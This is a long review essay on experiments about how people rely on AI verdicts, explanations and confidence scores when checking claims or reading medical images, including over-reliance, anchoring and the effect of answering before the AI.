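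The comparison within the experiment is firmer because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so we can conclude that the explanations reduced reading. Yet people with explanations said they had used the evidence in 65% to 71% of decisions, about as often as the control group (68%). The explanations quoted the documents, so some people may have counted the quotations as evidence or found that one document was enough. Relying on quotations saves time when they are fair, but a misleading selection is hard to notice without opening the source.

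The researchers also removed the names of the sources and told people to assume that all the documents were reasonably reliable. Participants complained about this and tried to guess the sources from the format, the language and especially the use of statistics. Some seem to have treated numbers as a sign that a document was credible. Removing the names kept people from relying on familiar brands, but it may have led them to rely on worse signs of credibility.

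### Trust and the use of evidence

People who trusted the AI more said they used the evidence less often (r = −.29, p < .001). The relationship is fairly weak, accounting for about 8% of the variation between people. According to the regression, someone who scored ten points higher on a trust scale from 10 to 50 reported using the evidence for about 10 percentage points fewer of the eight claims, a difference of less than one claim.

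Trust may have led people to skip the evidence, but skipping the evidence may also have kept their trust high. The researchers measured trust after people had finished all eight claims. By then, anyone who had read the documents carefully had probably noticed that many verdicts were wrong, which was a good reason to trust the AI less. People who skipped the documents had less chance to find out.

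Participants described influence in both directions between trust and checking. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Another trusted the AI less when its decision contradicted the evidence. The correlation could also arise because people who are suspicious by nature both check more and give lower trust ratings.

To test whether trust reduces checking, researchers could tell a random half of participants that the AI is usually right and the rest that it often makes mistakes, then count how many documents each group opens. The existing experiment shows at least that reading can fall for reasons other than trust. The explanations cut the share of people who opened everything by more than 25 percentage points, but average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups with explanations (33.4 and 33.9) and the control group (32.0).

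The published correlations probably contain a mistake. Across all participants, higher trust was correlated with using more of the AI's predictions (r = .425), but the paper also gives negative correlations between the two within every group (−.35, −.17 and −.35). Both could be true only if the groups differed greatly in average trust and use of the predictions, which they did not. The three negative figures average −.29, the same as the overall correlation between trust and the use of evidence, so they probably belong to that relationship.

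### A percentage, a hedge and a reason for doubt

An AI could express its doubt about the tea bags by attaching a confidence score of 73% to its verdict, by writing "I'm not sure, but this is probably true," or by pointing out that both documents mention tea bags without plastic.

A percentage shows the checker how much doubt there is. People can use it to compare claims and to set a cut-off for selective automation, and anyone with enough past verdicts can test its calibration. But it doesn't show where the problem is. A hedge is easier to read and can apply to one part of an answer, but people may disagree about what "probably" means. A stated reason shows the checker what to look at, though it doesn't measure the doubt. In this example, the reason would be enough to show that the claim is false.

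All three can mislead, and the materials in *Show me the evidence* show how a percentage or a reason can do so. The AI judged a claim about windmills false, with a confidence score of 31%. The instructions described the score as the AI's confidence that its verdict was correct, so 31%, read literally, means that the verdict is probably wrong.

The researchers had calculated the score from entropy, which measures how evenly the AI spreads its probability over the possible labels, in this case true, false and not enough information:

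H = −Σ p·log p

The most likely of three labels must have a probability of at least 33%, so 31% can't be the probability of the AI's top label. A common way to turn entropy into a certainty score is to divide it by its maximum and subtract the result from 1. With this method, an AI that gave "false" a probability of 80% and the other two labels 10% each would score only 42%. A checker who mistook that score for the chance that the verdict was right would doubt the AI far too much.

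The reasons for doubt were sometimes no better. The AI gave its verdict on the scone only 35% confidence, but all three points in the explanation were reasons to be more certain. For the windmill claim, one reason for doubt was that the phrase "expended to" in a document matched "invested in building" in the claim. A much better reason in the same document was that a badly placed windmill may never produce as much energy as it took to build, and the claim said only that a windmill "could" fail to do so.

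Some participants found these explanations contradictory and confusing, so the results are only weak evidence against explaining uncertainty in general. An explanation that identified a real conflict between the documents might work better.

A hedge's meaning can shift. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) examined five commercial language models and found that the topic and the conversation strongly influenced their use of uncertain language. "Probably" may therefore correspond to a different accuracy in a medical answer than in a history answer. The three-level signal that Agarwal and colleagues tested avoided this problem because each level had a fixed probability. A designer could do the same with words by linking each phrase to a measured range of accuracy.

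Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on hedges, which *Show me the evidence* discusses. They put phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." before an AI's answers and found that people over-relied on the answers less. However, people rarely checked the answers themselves, clicking on links only about 7% of the time, even though the questions were about health.

Later research has focused more on where the doubt appears. *U-Lens* (2026) reviews earlier work on long AI answers. It lists explanations of uncertainty and cues about which parts may be unreliable, as well as hedges and statements of confidence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared showing uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words), for the relations stated in an answer, and for the whole answer.

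Showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting its errors. Showing it for relations or for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. People who saw uncertainty for relations also clicked on fewer links and did fewer web searches, though they didn't agree with the AI more often. Perhaps they took the detailed display as a sign that someone had already checked the answer.

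That experiment compared levels of detail, not words against numbers. *Show me the evidence* compared a number with the same number plus reasons. To choose between a percentage, a hedge and a reason, researchers would need to express the same doubt in each form, show each form to a different group, and measure people's accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

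### Journalists and crowdworkers

Most participants described so far were ordinary online workers. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, also tested journalists. Their 433 participants, 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists, judged eight news articles.

In the study's human-first workflow, people rated how truthful an article was, saw the AI's truthfulness rating on a scale from 0 to 100%, and then rated the article again. The AI's rating served as its verdict, with no separate confidence score. One group saw only this rating. A second group also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw the rating with a short written explanation. The researchers simulated the AI and used explanations written by people, so the explanations may have been better than a real system's.

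| | Accuracy before seeing the AI | Accuracy after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The AI was right on six of the eight articles, or 75%. Crowdworkers reached 82% with its help, beating the AI alone, which is a case of complementarity. Journalists were already much more accurate than the AI and gained almost nothing from its help.

Schmitt and colleagues' design made complementarity easier to achieve. They deliberately put the AI's two wrong ratings on articles that were clearly true or clearly fake, so that people could spot the errors more easily. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the AI's errors fell on sentences that people also found harder. If Schmitt's AI had made errors like those, the crowdworkers would probably have corrected fewer of them.

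To see how far people followed the AI, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to its rating each person moved:

AI preference = (second rating − first rating) / (AI's rating − first rating)

The score is limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose someone first rates a fake article at 20%, sees an AI rating of 90% and changes their rating to 55%. The score is 35/70, or 0.5, because the person moved halfway to the AI's wrong rating.

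Both groups moved less towards the wrong ratings than towards the right ones, and journalists moved much less than crowdworkers. But on the two articles the AI had mislabelled, both groups' judgments got worse after they saw its rating. Journalists also reported less trust in the AI than crowdworkers did when they saw only its rating (p = .03) or its rating with highlights (p = .04). With written explanations, the two groups' trust did not differ significantly.

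Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations brought crowdworkers close to the level of experts, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference in accuracy between journalists and crowdworkers was not significant with written explanations (p = .32), but it was not significant with the rating alone either (p = .06). Each version had at most ten journalists, so the study could have missed even a large difference.

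A second paper on the experiment, *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), warns that explanations can lead to overconfidence. The questionnaires covered trust, usefulness and how easy the explanations were to understand, but not how sure people were of their own answers. Explanations did raise crowdworkers' trust in the AI, and crowdworkers moved further than journalists towards its wrong ratings. The published results for the mislabelled articles combine all three versions, so they can't show whether explanations moved crowdworkers further towards the wrong ratings than the AI's rating alone did.

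The second paper should not count as a replication, because many of its test results are identical to those published in 2024. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, also says it draws on the experiment with over 400 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. The paper gives a total of 406 participants, including the journalists, which conflicts with the earlier count of 433.

It does add some new results. Accuracy varied more from person to person with written explanations than with the other versions. When people could suggest improvements, 20.3% of those who had seen only the AI's rating asked for an explanation of it, compared with 10.0% of those shown highlights and 8.3% of those shown written explanations. About 69% of answers to a question on how people judge an article mentioned the reputation of its source, the same information that participants in *Show me the evidence* missed.

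### The screen that is missing

Neither experiment had a group that saw evidence without the AI's verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, people used 35.7% of the AI's wrong predictions, but without such a group we can't tell how many of those mistakes the verdict caused.

The experiment can't measure the benefit of the evidence either, because everyone could open the documents. The researchers credit the documents with helping people judge the AI, which is plausible, but testing this would require a group that sees the verdict without the documents. Measuring what the verdict adds to the documents would require another group that sees only the documents.

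Schmitt and colleagues collected judgments before people saw the AI's rating, so their study can show how the rating changed people's view of an article. But people made those first judgments without the highlights or explanations, and nobody saw these without the rating. Jain and colleagues included a display that showed only evidence. When the AI was wrong, people were more accurate with this display than with one that also showed reasoning and a verdict.

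## AI verdicts and evidence shown to news readers

Most of the participants described so far were asked to check claims, and some earned a bonus for doing it well. People who see a headline in a news feed have no such task. They often already have an opinion of the politician or party in the story, and being wrong has no consequences for them, so a web search is rarely worth the effort. They may also share a headline because it is funny or embarrasses the other side, so a fact-check may change what they believe without changing what they share.

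Experiments on news readers often measure discernment, the percentage of true headlines people believe minus the percentage of false ones they believe. When half of the headlines are true, accuracy is 50% plus half of the discernment, so a 10-point gain in discernment is a 5-point gain in accuracy. Sharing discernment is the percentage of true headlines people would share minus the percentage of false ones they would share.

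### Forty headlines and an early ChatGPT

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political stories formatted as Facebook posts. They used quotas to match the sample to the population on age, education, party and other traits. Half the stories were true and came from mainstream news outlets, and half were false and came from the fact-checking site Snopes. Half favoured Democrats and half Republicans. The researchers asked separate groups whether they believed each headline and whether they would share it, because thinking about accuracy can change what people share.

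One group saw only the stories. A second also saw ChatGPT's fact-check under every story, and a third could click a button to reveal it. A fourth saw fact-checks written by people. Each of these gave a plain verdict, which was always correct, followed by whether the publisher was trustworthy and a few supporting details.

The researchers gave ChatGPT each headline once, on a single day in January 2023, and asked whether the headline was likely to be true. The model was a version of GPT-3.5 that is no longer available, and DeVerna called it "now outdated" in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*.

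| Shown with the headline | Change in belief discernment | Change in sharing discernment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's fact-check, always | −4.5 points | −0.4 points |
| ChatGPT's fact-check, on request | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Human-written fact-check | +18.1 points | +9.0 points |

Only the changes for the human-written fact-checks were significant. Without help, people believed true headlines about 39 percentage points more often than false ones, which converts to an accuracy of about 70%. The same conversion gives about 67% when every story had ChatGPT's fact-check and 79% with the human-written ones.

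This comparison doesn't show that people write better fact-checks than an AI. The human-written fact-checks were always right and always gave a verdict, while ChatGPT often gave none. They also drew on the publisher's reputation, and only the ChatGPT groups learned who or what had written their fact-checks. The researchers added the human-written condition at reviewers' request and ran it in 2024, a year after the others, so participants weren't randomly assigned between it and the other conditions.

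The participants were also more attentive than many news readers. The researchers warned everyone that one headline would say the sky is yellow and asked them to answer "yes" to it. More than half of the people in every group with a recorded failure rate failed this check, and the researchers excluded them.

### Why catching 90% of the false headlines didn't help

ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false, the 90% reported in the paper's abstract. It did much worse on the 20 true ones, calling three true and four false and giving no clear verdict on the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts "unsure" as wrong and puts ChatGPT's overall accuracy at 52%, considerably lower than that of unaided readers.

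ChatGPT had no access to current news. When the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact tested it for *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*, nearly every answer included a reminder that its knowledge ended in September 2021. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that it did better on the false headlines because they were older and so may have been in its training data.

The next table compares people who always saw ChatGPT's fact-check with people who saw none. The changes are in percentage points and come from regressions that adjust for age and education.

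| Headline | ChatGPT's answer | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | +4.8 | +9.1 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +4.5 |
| True | False | 4 | −12.0 | +1.5 |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.8 | +7.8 |
| False | False | 18 | +2.9 | +4.7 |

When weighted by the number of headlines, belief in true stories fell by 0.9 points and belief in false stories rose by 3.6 points, which together make up the 4.5-point loss of discernment.

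ChatGPT's 18 correct "false" verdicts did not detectably lower readers' belief in those headlines. The estimated effect was a slight increase in belief, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of about 9, after accounting for repeated judgments by the same people and of the same headlines. ChatGPT's accuracy on false headlines therefore helped readers little, if at all.

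The human-written fact-checks had little effect on false headlines either. Of their 18.1-point gain, 15.6 points came from greater belief in true headlines and only about 2.4 from less belief in false ones. Perhaps most people who could be persuaded to reject a false headline had already done so. Fact-checks helped these readers mainly by confirming true news, but ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines.

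People did, however, over-rely on ChatGPT's mistaken verdicts. In the unadjusted data, belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by 12.8 points (p < .001). ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so the experiment can't show how readily people would have believed one if it had.

People who saw ChatGPT's fact-checks were about 5 points more willing to share both true and false headlines, so sharing discernment barely changed. Only two of the separate increases were significant in the main analysis. Willingness to share rose by 11.1 points for true headlines that ChatGPT confirmed (p = .02) and by 9.8 points for false headlines it was unsure about (p = .05).

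### What "unsure" did to belief

Showing readers ChatGPT's verdicts raised belief in the two false headlines for which the verdict was uncertain by 9.1 points in the unadjusted data (p = .03). Belief in the 13 true headlines with uncertain verdicts barely changed.

The wording may have played a part. ChatGPT often began its uncertain answers with "It is possible that" and then said it had no information on whether the event had happened. A reader could take the opening as mild support. "Unsure" may also have looked favourable beside the 22 headlines that ChatGPT called false. If either explanation is right, belief in the true headlines should also have risen somewhat, though it had less room to rise because people already believed those headlines more often.

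The study used only two headlines, and every participant saw both with the same answers, so something peculiar to either story could have produced the whole effect. DeVerna and colleagues also point to earlier research in which readers tended to treat an uncertain fact-check as a sign that the claim was false. A better test would keep the headline fixed and randomly vary whether the answer below it is "false", "unsure" or missing.

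The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding by Kim, Liao and colleagues that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance. In their experiment, the AI still gave an answer and the hedge was a reason to discount it, whereas ChatGPT's uncertain fact-checks often gave readers no answer.

In this set, 13 of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about were true. Someone who rejected everything it called false and believed the rest would have been right on 34 of 40 headlines, or 85%. Readers had no way of knowing this, and the rule would fail badly on fresh rumours, because a model without web access would be unsure about them whether or not they were true. A checker could at least state why it is unsure. Readers could look into a disagreement between two reliable sources, though being told that an event happened after the model's training data ends would not help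 them judge whether the story is true.

### People who asked for the fact-check

In the on-request condition, participants opened an average of about 22 of the 40 fact-checks, but about half opened nearly all of them (36.7 on average) and the rest opened only a handful (7.5 on average).

Belief in false headlines was 29 points higher among people who had opened a fact-check correctly calling the headline false than among people who had left it closed. Because people chose whether to open the fact-checks, this gap doesn't establish that the fact-checks backfired. Some of those who opened one may have wanted confirmation of a story they already believed, and others may have been inclined to click on things and to answer "yes".

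A rough comparison with the control group suggests that nearly all of the 29-point gap came from who clicked rather than from what they read. People opened fact-checks for 54% of the false headlines. If opening one had raised belief by 29 points, belief across the whole group should have been about 16 points higher than in the control group, but it was half a point higher.

Readers who opened the fact-checks were also 17 points less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had called false. The fact-checks probably caused some of this gap, because belief in the same headlines fell by 13 points when the researchers randomly assigned people to see the fact-checks.

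The researchers also assigned the button itself at random, so its overall effect can be measured. It changed belief discernment by −0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.5 to +5.0. To learn what the fact-checks do to people who want them, researchers could show the answer to a random half of those who click. (Experiments on decision tasks, covered later, have also tested AI answers on request.)

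### A newer test with live chatbots

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) gave people a live chatbot with web access and let them ask as many questions as they liked. It also found that wrong verdicts significantly influenced what people believed. The researchers contrast their results on the average benefit with the earlier finding that ChatGPT did not significantly help people tell true headlines from false ones.

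They offer three possible reasons. Their chatbots were set up for fact-checking and could search the web. Their headlines were all less than six months old, whereas the earlier ones varied widely in age. And their participants could question the chatbot instead of reading a screenshot of one answer. All three changed at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Web access is a likely candidate, since the older model was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines and the human-written fact-checks had helped by confirming true news.

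So the 2024 result is poor evidence that AI fact-checks don't help readers today. The finding that people follow wrong verdicts has held up better, though a more accurate chatbot will give them fewer wrong verdicts.

### Fact-checks with the verdict removed

In *Fake News and True News Assessment* (2025), Baiyere, Bauer, Constantiou and Hardt tested what they call discursive evidence, information that helps a reader judge a claim but includes no verdict on whether it is true. The evidence came from people and search engines, not from an AI.

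They ran three online experiments with Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Participants judged 22 true and false news claims. Some saw only the claim. Others also saw evidence that was either "curated" (a summary from the fact-checking site PolitiFact with the final rating removed) or "uncurated" (the raw results of a web search for the claim).

Copenhagen Business School's *We are poor at spotting fake news* reports that about 1,300 participants were right roughly 60% of the time without useful help. Curated evidence raised this to 66%, while search results produced no overall gain. A research brief from the Smith School of Business puts the gain from curated evidence at 6 to 7 points across the studies.

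The search results did change people's answers, but the changes cancelled out. For example, if vague results make everyone a little more doubtful, people reject more false claims but also more true ones, and average accuracy stays the same. To study this, researchers in the third experiment sorted pieces of evidence into helpful, related and irrelevant ones. Helpful items improved judgments of both true and false claims. Weaker items could improve judgments of one kind of claim while worsening judgments of the other, and the Smith brief says that they sometimes made people worse at recognising true claims. Similarly, Irons and colleagues found that people with only three paragraphs of an article rejected more of the AI's correct answers.

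In *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023), students rated news items before and after searching online. Their ratings of true items improved (p < .001), but their ratings of false items did not (p = .79), and the search may have convinced some of them that a false story was true. Search results alone did little to help the Google DeepMind raters either.

Baiyere and colleagues also found an easier way to make search results useful. Some participants did a short word puzzle about truth and lies before judging the claims, and accuracy rose by about four points. Smith School of Business' *Can This New Way to Fight Misinformation Work?* says that neither good evidence nor the puzzle was enough alone, but the journal abstract reports a general improvement from strong evidence and presents the puzzle as a way to increase the effect of some evidence. The puzzle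 may have worked because it made people realize they were about to be tested on spotting lies. If so, its effect would probably wear off in daily use.

People revised their judgments about as much whether the evidence favoured their party or went against it. DeVerna and colleagues likewise found little sign that a headline's political slant changed their main results.

Hardt thinks people accept a conclusion more readily when they reach it themselves, and he takes the results to suggest that neutral information works better than a warning that a story is false. But the reported comparisons were between the evidence and either no evidence or search results. None used the same text with its verdict left in, so they don't test whether neutral information works better. The human-written fact-checks in DeVerna's study opened with a blunt verdict, and accuracy still rose by about 9 points. We can't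 rank the two gains because the headlines and participants were different, but DeVerna's readers showed no sign of resisting a verdict.

A fact-checker's summary also differs from the evidence-only display defined earlier. The fact-checker already knew the answer and chose material to support it, so a reader can often guess the missing rating. The summaries were also presumably right nearly every time. The main argument for hiding an AI's verdict is that it may be wrong, and an experiment that uses reliable fact-checks can't show how much hiding the verdict protects readers. The researchers propose having a language model pick out helpful search results. That version would need its own test, including cases where the model picks badly.

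### Trust in AI and human fact-checkers

Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, asked whether readers trust an AI that flags misinformation. They randomly assigned 291 American adults to one of six versions of a simulated social media feed. The fact-checker was either an AI or a person, and it either gave evidence that contradicted the post, pointed to suspicious wording, or gave no explanation.

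Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* reports that participants, who saw six headlines, trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally overall. The researchers attribute this to two opposing beliefs about machines. People who thought of machines as objective and precise trusted the AI more, while those who thought of them as lacking human judgment trusted it less. Flags that cited evidence were easier to understand than flags based on wording, but they made people more likely to think an AI lacks the judgment needed for the job.

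"Equally" is approximate, because with about 145 people for each source, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than a third of a standard deviation.

The main outcome was trust, not accuracy. Trust is useful only if it is higher when the flag is right than when it is wrong. Irons and colleagues found that explanations raised people's trust in an AI while people caught far fewer of its errors. So the finding that readers prefer explained flags to unexplained ones is a reason to expect that they will like explanations, but it is not evidence that explanations help them.

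### What carries over to paid checkers

Wrong AI verdicts probably mislead news readers as well as paid raters. DeVerna's readers became 13 points less accurate on true headlines that ChatGPT called false, and paid raters at Google DeepMind showed a similar loss when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Wrong verdicts may influence trained people less, as Schmitt and colleagues found when they tested journalists.

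Good evidence should also help paid checkers who are new to the work, since Baiyere's participants were themselves paid online workers judging claims. In *Searching for or reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers’ misinformation judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2023), liberal and conservative crowdworkers judged 374 articles with and without research. Searching for evidence or reviewing it improved their judgments and reduced partisan bias. Experienced checkers may gain less, since the benefit of quotations disappeared among the more practised raters at Google DeepMind.

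The 2024 experiment found no average benefit, but this is weak evidence about paid checkers because the result depended on an old model that could confirm hardly any recent news. The sharing results don't apply to paid checkers. The differences between people who did and didn't click don't apply either, because an employer can require checkers to open the evidence.

How an AI verdict of "unsure" affects paid checkers is still unknown. DeVerna's participants could answer only "yes" or "no", so they had to turn an uncertain fact-check into one or the other. A paid checker who can keep searching or pass the claim to a colleague could treat "unsure" as a reason to do so. An experiment on paid checkers would need to measure whether they search longer after seeing "unsure", as well as their final decisions.

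## Anchoring on an AI's prediction, and what time and order change

The experiments in this section study tasks other than fact-checking. In two, online workers predict whether students will pass a class, and in the rest, medical specialists read clinical images or work through cases. These experiments come closer than the fact-checking studies to isolating anchoring and order because most of the evidence is already on the screen. Researchers can change how long people have, or whether they answer before seeing the AI's prediction, without also changing how much evidence they find.

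### More time to reject a wrong prediction

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked whether people accept wrong predictions partly because they lack the time to move away from them. They showed 47 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk ten facts about a student, such as absences and past failures, and asked whether the student would pass. Participants first practised on 15 students and heard that the AI was 85% accurate. The researchers had picked the practice students to make that figure true, but on the full test set the AI was 66.5% accurate.

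Each participant then judged 36 students with the AI's prediction on the screen. For eight of these students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction that the AI had made with medium confidence. Someone who had learned the task had a fair chance of spotting these errors. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early. The students were grouped into blocks by time, and the order of the blocks was random.

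People rejected 48% of the reversed, and therefore wrong, predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25, the longest time allowed. The rejection rate rose by an estimated average of about one percentage point per second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8).

On the other 28 students, people disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit. The published accuracy of the displayed predictions, 58.3%, implies that the AI was wrong on seven of these 28, or 25%. So people can have caught at most about 40% of its genuine errors.

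It is also unclear whether the extra seconds weakened an anchor. Someone with 10 seconds to read ten facts may not finish, and would probably do better with 25 seconds even without an AI prediction. The experiment had no group without the AI, so it can't separate the effect of more reading time from that of weaker anchoring.

Newer evidence suggests that people rely on an AI more when they are hurried. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier one, and its influence grew under the time limit. Experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one after bad advice at a rate of about 7%. The time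 limit didn't raise that rate, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI improved performance on average, though, so some of the extra reliance under time pressure may have been sensible.

### Giving the extra time to uncertain predictions

If more time helps people resist wrong predictions, it helps most where the AI is often wrong. Rastogi and colleagues therefore proposed giving people the longest time on predictions with low AI confidence and the shortest on the others. They proved that this is the best way to divide a fixed total time, provided that more time raises accuracy when the AI's confidence is low and lowers it when the confidence is high.

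The researchers tested the policy on 479 people, who judged 40 students each. This time the AI used only seven of the ten facts, so people had information that it lacked. Half of its predictions had low confidence.

| Group | Seconds per low-confidence prediction | Accuracy where the AI was unsure and wrong | Accuracy on all 40 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, equal time for every student | 17.5 | 36.4% | 61.5% |
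| AI, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 25 | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with a "low" or "high" confidence label | 25 | 43.8% | 61.9% |

The AI alone scored 60%. None of the policies raised overall accuracy significantly above that of people working without it.

Extra time alone, 25 seconds instead of 17.5, raised accuracy by only about one point when the AI was wrong and unsure. At the rate found in the first experiment, the gain should have been seven or eight points. It was probably smaller because these were genuine errors, not correct predictions that had been reversed. Adding the confidence label raised accuracy by another six points, and the labelled group did significantly better on these errors than the other groups with AI (p = .003). No group saw the label with equal time for every student, so we can't tell whether the label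 would have worked without the extra time.

Without the label, the policy also led people to follow the AI's confident predictions less often (84% of the time, compared with about 88% under equal or random timing). The researchers suspect that people came to distrust the AI because they spent most of their time looking at its weakest predictions.

The experiment is stronger evidence that people over-rely on AI predictions than that a remedy works. People given the same 25 seconds were right 24 percentage points less often when they saw a wrong, low-confidence prediction than when they saw no prediction (p < .001).

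### Reading an X-ray before or after seeing the AI's findings

A designer can also change the order, by asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags together with the X-ray (AI-first), and the other eight gave a provisional reading before seeing them (human-first).

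The correct answer was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists. The researchers favoured images on which those radiologists had disagreed, to make the task harder.

| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Agreement where the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Agreement where the AI was wrong* | 38% | 34% |
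| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |
| Second opinion wanted on a finding the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only findings on which experts usually agree.

Radiologists who immediately saw the AI's findings agreed with it more, whether it was right or wrong. The difference in overall agreement was significant (p = .04, one-sided), but most of the other differences are too small to trust with 19 people. For example, the four-point difference when the AI was wrong is about the size of its standard error.

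The near-tie in accuracy is not very informative, because only 7% of the findings were present. Someone who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%, higher than either group. The AI alone scored 94%.

The requests for second opinions are harder to interpret. When radiologists reported something the AI hadn't flagged, those in the AI-first group more often wanted a colleague to look. For critical findings, the rates were 22% in that group and 9% in the other. The AI-first radiologists may have taken the disagreement more seriously, or just been less sure of themselves. In practice, a second opinion could catch some of the errors that an AI-first workflow makes more likely, but nobody gave one in the experiment.

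### Anchoring, good use of information or less effort

People may agree with an AI because its answer anchors them, because it is useful information, or because it lets them do less work.

The student experiment shows how hard it is to separate anchoring from a reasonable response to information. The students were told that the AI was right 85% of the time, which gives odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of its prediction. A person who is right 62% of the time has odds of only 1.6 to 1 for their own, so anyone who believed the claim should have adopted the AI's prediction whenever the two conflicted. In fact the AI was right 60% of the time overall and 70% on the confident half of its predictions, so its low-confidence predictions were right only half the time. The false claim about accuracy could have caused the whole 24-point loss without any anchoring.

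An AI's good record can mislead professionals in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with a simulated AI. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% and 19.8% of the time. Part of each gap arose because correct suggestions helped the radiologists.

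Researchers could separate the effect of anchoring from the effect of information by giving one group random predictions, telling them the predictions are random, and testing whether the predictions still influence them. According to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, even random numbers can shift people's estimates.

Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring as giving the AI's prediction a weight above 1, the weight it has under Bayes' rule. The online fact-checkers who saw only a probability gave it a weight of 0.8, so by this definition they weren't anchored.

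Another test for anchoring is to compare people who see the AI's prediction first with people who make their own judgment first. A person who used all the information rationally would reach the same final answer in either order, so a real difference means that at least one group isn't doing so. It doesn't show which group is making the mistake, because the AI-first group may give the AI too much weight or the human-first group too little.

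In the X-ray study, a finding scored at 61% confidence came with a flag and one scored at 59% did not, though the two scores mean almost the same thing. At the 60% threshold, the chance that a radiologist reported the finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and by 11 in the human-first group (p < .01 for the difference). The human-first radiologists had settled nearly all their answers before any flag appeared, so most of their jump probably reflects the findings themselves. That leaves about 13 points for the flag, far more than a two-point difference in confidence could justify. The flag acted like a bare verdict added to a confidence score. It may have worked by drawing attention, since red triangles also marked the flagged findings in a menu. The effect was weaker for critical findings, where mistakes matter most. Radiologists in the two groups reported flagged critical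 findings almost equally often (67% and 65%).

The two groups took equal time, so there is no sign that the AI-first group worked less, although individual averages ranged from about one minute to over six. But people can spend the same amount of time looking at different things. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists read chest X-rays with or without AI predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't use. The history should matter somewhat less once an AI has made the image easier to interpret, but the actual drop was about 2.6 times what a Bayesian calculation would justify. The radiologists stayed active but paid less attention to information that the AI lacked.

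An experiment could separate effort from anchoring by recording which evidence people open and for how long, and by including a group that has to study the evidence before seeing the AI's answer but doesn't have to commit to a judgment. If that group did as well as people who had to write down a judgment first, the benefit would come from the early work rather than from writing an answer down.

### Attachment to a first answer

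When people answer before seeing the AI's output, their own answer can become the anchor. The eight radiologists who read first made 10,560 provisional judgments and changed 70 of them after seeing the AI's findings. They revised only 5% of the judgments that conflicted with the AI.

The radiologists were probably wrong to reject the AI's answer so often. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was four points more accurate. A finding is either present or absent, so exactly one side is right in each disagreement. That 11% therefore splits into about 7.5% where the AI was right and 3.5% where the radiologists were. By these rounded figures, the AI was right in roughly two out of three disagreements.

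Fogliato and colleagues think the second step is part of the problem because it makes people reopen work they have just finished. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's prediction rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 in the other group, though both groups took about the same time. People who have already given an answer may also look for reasons to keep it, or dislike being corrected.

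The dislike may be stronger among senior people. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced specialists in rehabilitation medicine diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos under both workflows. Answering first helped on cases of medium difficulty but could lower performance on difficult ones. The researchers attribute this drop to experts defending their professional identity. Seeing the AI's answer at once reduced this resistance but risked over-reliance on the AI in simpler cases. With only 30 participants, the study needs to be replicated before anyone builds a workflow on a pattern that depends on both case difficulty and professional identity.

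### Newer comparisons of the two orders

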